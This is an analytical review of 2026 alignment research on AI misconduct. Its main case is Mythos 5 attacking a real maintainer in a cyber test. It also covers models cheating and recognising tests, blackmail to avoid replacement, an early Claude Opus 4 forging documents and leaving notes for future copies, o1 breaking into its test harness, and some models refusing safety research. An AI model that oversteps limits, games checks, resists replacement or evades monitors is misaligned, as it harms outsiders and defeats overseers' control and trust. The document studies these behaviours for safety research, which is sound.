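Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access to find out whether the model had made an honest mistake. During a long task, the system periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it about what it was doing.

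After about four additions of information about who would be harmed, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic ran its own replays of the attack. According to Tech Times UK, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays that started in the middle or later stages, and in 5% of replays with added evidence that the targets were real.

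These results bear directly on the argument between Soares and Pope about whether an AI that knows what people value will act on it. Mythos 5 could judge the attack correctly and still carry it out, though the questions and the attacks came in separate runs, so this doesn't mean that the model admitted the harm each time and then went ahead. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a smaller gap between judgment and action. For three of the five, the gap was slight or absent when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The sixth model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

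Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. This fits Belrose and Pope's view that different situations trigger different habits in an AI better than it fits the idea that an AI has a single goal in a slot. But it weakens their argument that language models' good moral judgements are a reason to expect good values, because here the judgements were a poor guide to what the model would do.

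### Motivated reasoning and cheating

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models, including Mythos 5, gave for concluding that their victims were simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, though Anthropic had deployed it in June 2026. It also argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. That argument assumes that the attack was authorised, which was the point in question.

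All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was most likely task completion. But they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model, and they describe their evidence about the cause as fairly indirect. The bad reasoning may have led Mythos 5 to attack, or it may only have justified a plan the model was already following.

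Mythos 5 pursued the aim its testers had given it, but by means they had not allowed. It deceived the maintainer, apparently to win the challenge, so none of this is scheming in Carlsmith's sense.

The conduct fits AISI's definition of cheating much better. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or limits to reach a goal by a shortcut, with or without an intention to deceive. AISI used a language model to search records of its cyber tests for cheating, and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. One test was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert.

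Belrose's argument that a secret plan is useless for earning good ratings does not apply to cheating, which raises the ratings if the people or programs giving them don't notice. Suppose honest work succeeds at a task 20% of the time and cheating succeeds 50% of the time. If developers catch a fraction d of the successful cheats and give them no reward, cheating earns 0.5 × (1 − d) on average, and honest work earns 0.2. Developers have to catch more than 60% of the successful cheats for honest work to earn more. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so cheating earns more unless developers catch every case or punish the ones they catch.

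Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to Mythos 5's reasoning. If concluding that an action is acceptable lets a model finish more tasks, training may reinforce that conclusion even when the evidence does not support it. This is a version of the problem Marks raised in 2023, that training can reward answers that only look good, and white-box optimisation does not solve it.

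Mythos 5 attacked strangers without needing a hidden aim, so its behaviour does not contradict Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate for spontaneous scheming. But it is evidence against their broader claim that AI is easy to control, because the developer that trained the model had full access to its weights.

### Looking for sabotage

A more direct way to look for schemers is to give models a chance to sabotage work that a schemer would want to fail. UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research, and neither attempted it spontaneously. Similar tests of GPT-5 and three earlier Claude models found no sabotage either. Two of those Claude models often refused to help, for example with research into reducing a model's autonomy. These refusals are inconvenient for safety researchers, but a schemer would pretend to cooperate rather than refuse openly.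 Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused much less often.

The results favour the optimists, but how strongly depends on how often a schemer would reveal itself. Starting from Carlsmith's 25% probability that a given model is scheming, a clean result lowers the probability to about 14% if a schemer would have attempted sabotage in these tests half the time. If it would have done so 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a test that exposes schemers 99.7% of the time. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested, and it had tried only a limited number of situations. It also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

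*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on Anthropic's own records to describe four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cyber tests. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This makes its mistake more understandable than Mythos 5's in the replays. Anthropic first found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found all four cases and no others as serious.

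The rate of four in 481 million is so low partly because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The first search covered cyber tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three cases in 141,000, or about 1 in 47,000. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. An average over everything a model does is a poor guide to how it will behave in the few situations that give it both an opportunity and an incentive to misbehave. The search also looked for unauthorised access to real systems, so it could not show whether a well-behaved model had a hidden aim.

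### Whether newer models improved

To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed several times at a cyber challenge. They recorded how often it then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table also gives the main reason found in the models' written reasoning when they did not try.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
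|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

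The most encouraging result for the optimists is the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in one run out of 300. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June, and AISI published the comparison in October. If training caused the drop, developers can greatly reduce a serious fault within months, even when outside investigators are still unsure what caused the fault. This fits Pope's point that white-box optimisation works for people who do not understand the system.

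The complication is that the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment, and models that suspected this generally did not attack. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of its runs. To see how much this could explain, suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test. Then

observed attack rate = attack rate without suspicion × share of runs without suspicion

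Mythos 5's attack rate comes to about 61% in runs where it did not suspect a test. If Mythos 5.1 had the same rate in such runs, it must have suspected a test in more than 99% of all its runs for its overall rate to be 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be about 3%, still a great improvement over Mythos 5.

So some of the improvement is probably real. But this calculation assumes that suspicion is equally likely in every run. A model might become suspicious mainly when it notices an opportunity to attack, and it might suspect a test without writing down its suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

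Test awareness also matters for the debate about scheming, since a schemer must be able to tell when people are checking its behaviour. These models often could, and they behaved better when they did. A schemer would act this way, but so would a harmless model that had learned which behaviour passes alignment tests. The study found no sign that the models were protecting an aim.

The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5's usual reason for not attacking was that it predicted the attack would fail, so its result is little evidence of what it would do if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often if the runs had been longer. Opus 5.5 gave the right kind of reason for not attacking, but even 300 independent runs without an attack would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about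 1%. Its runs were not fully independent, because there were three in each of 100 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger.

OpenAI's results got worse, rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that the results of its actions were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability might partly explain the increase, since a more capable model gets past obstacles that stopped an earlier one. This is a problem for Belrose and Pope's plan to use each generation of AI to help control the next. One generation may behave well partly because it lacks the ability to misbehave, and its behaviour would then be a poor guide to that of its successors.

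In AISI's wider study of cheating, more capable models did not cheat more often overall. AISI concluded that developers' training techniques, including alignment training, strongly affect how often models cheat. This supports the optimists' view that developers' choices matter and counts against the idea that capable models inevitably behave badly.

The improvement also came after people had found the problem, whereas Belrose had expected training to remove even secret plans that nobody had noticed. The two-weight model with a trigger showed that training may not remove such plans.

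### MIRI's opposite reading

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, draws the opposite conclusion from recent models. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that developers grow AIs by automated processes and do not understand the result, so they can only patch faults by trial and error.

Its first example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk said that adjusting the instructions had not worked and that the problem lay deeper in the model. The example shows that instructions can be unreliable, but Belrose and Pope could accept that, since their argument is about training. Grok is better evidence for MIRI's point about trial and error, since xAI evidently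 did not foresee what its instruction would do.

MIRI also cites tests by Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which models from every developer they tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The tests gave the models a conflict with few other options, and the models explained their actions in their written reasoning. The results show that a model can treat its own replacement as something to prevent, which is part of what would motivate a schemer, but they don't show that training had given these models a hidden goal.

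The closest case to scheming in MIRI's memo involves an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it forging legal documents, trying to write self-spreading programs and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. This should surprise someone who put the probability of scheming at 0.1%, but how much depends on where the aim came from. Apollo studies "in-context scheming", which arises from the situation a model is in. Belrose and Pope's estimate is about models that acquire a lasting hidden aim in training, which is harder to demonstrate.

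Another of MIRI's examples resembles the Mythos 5 incident. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a capture-the-flag challenge in which one of the target computers had failed to start. The model found a flaw that let it into the program running the test, and restarted the target with instructions to output the flag. In this case, in AISI's impossible test and in the July 2026 incident, the intended route was blocked and the model found another. Developers could address this pattern by including impossible tasks in training and rewarding a model for admitting that it can't complete them. Training against an aim that never showed in the model's behavior would be much harder.

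MIRI's strongest point is that AIs can recognise tests and act innocently to pass ones they would otherwise fail, for which it cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025). AISI's difficulty in interpreting the results for Anthropic's newer models is a practical example. If developers can't tell whether training has improved a model or only taught it to recognise a test, they lose the evaluation step of Belrose's feedback loop, however precisely they can correct the model.

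But the title of MIRI's memo claims more than its evidence supports. The memo starts from the view that current techniques cannot make superintelligent AI safe, and treats the failures of existing models as early signs of this. It does not discuss the large differences between models, which suggest that developers have considerable influence over how existing systems behave. That influence could still be far too little to make a superintelligent system as reliable as it would need to be.

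### What access to internals has provided

AISI's investigation used some of the advantages that Pope had listed in 2023. The researchers returned ten models to the same moment in the incident 225 times each, changed what the models remembered, and compared the results, which nobody could do with a human attacker. These experiments relied on copying a model and editing its text, which did not require access to its weights.

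The investigators' other main source was the models' written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it. But only 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm. In AISI's study of cheating, models often did not mention a cheat in their reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Developers can make an AI explain itself in ordinary language, as Belrose had told Byrnes, but the explanation may be mistaken or incomplete even if the model is not scheming.

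Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. White-box monitors, which examine a model's activations directly, could help supply the missing information. For example, they might show whether a model suspects it is being tested even when it hasn't said so, which would help determine how much Anthropic's newer models have really improved.

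Anthropic now runs monitors of this kind in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can be useful as a second one. If people reading a model's outputs catch 80% of serious misconduct and a white-box monitor catches half of the rest, the two together catch 90%. But the monitor adds nothing if it detects only cases that people would have caught anyway. Its value depends on how many of the cases missed by other methods it catches, and developers have few known examples of those to test it on.

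The team's change of direction also suggests how hard it is to understand a model. Anthropic's researchers had aimed to explain a network's mechanisms completely by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. They now focus on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering, and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

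These changes bear out Soares's warning that researchers would be slow to understand what goes on inside AIs. They do not refute Pope's argument, which never depended on such understanding. The truth probes on quirky models also showed that simple tools can be useful without a full explanation. But Lindsey reports a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Full access to the weights lets developers apply a correction very efficiently, but in 2026 they still had trouble finding out which correction a model needed and whether it had worked.
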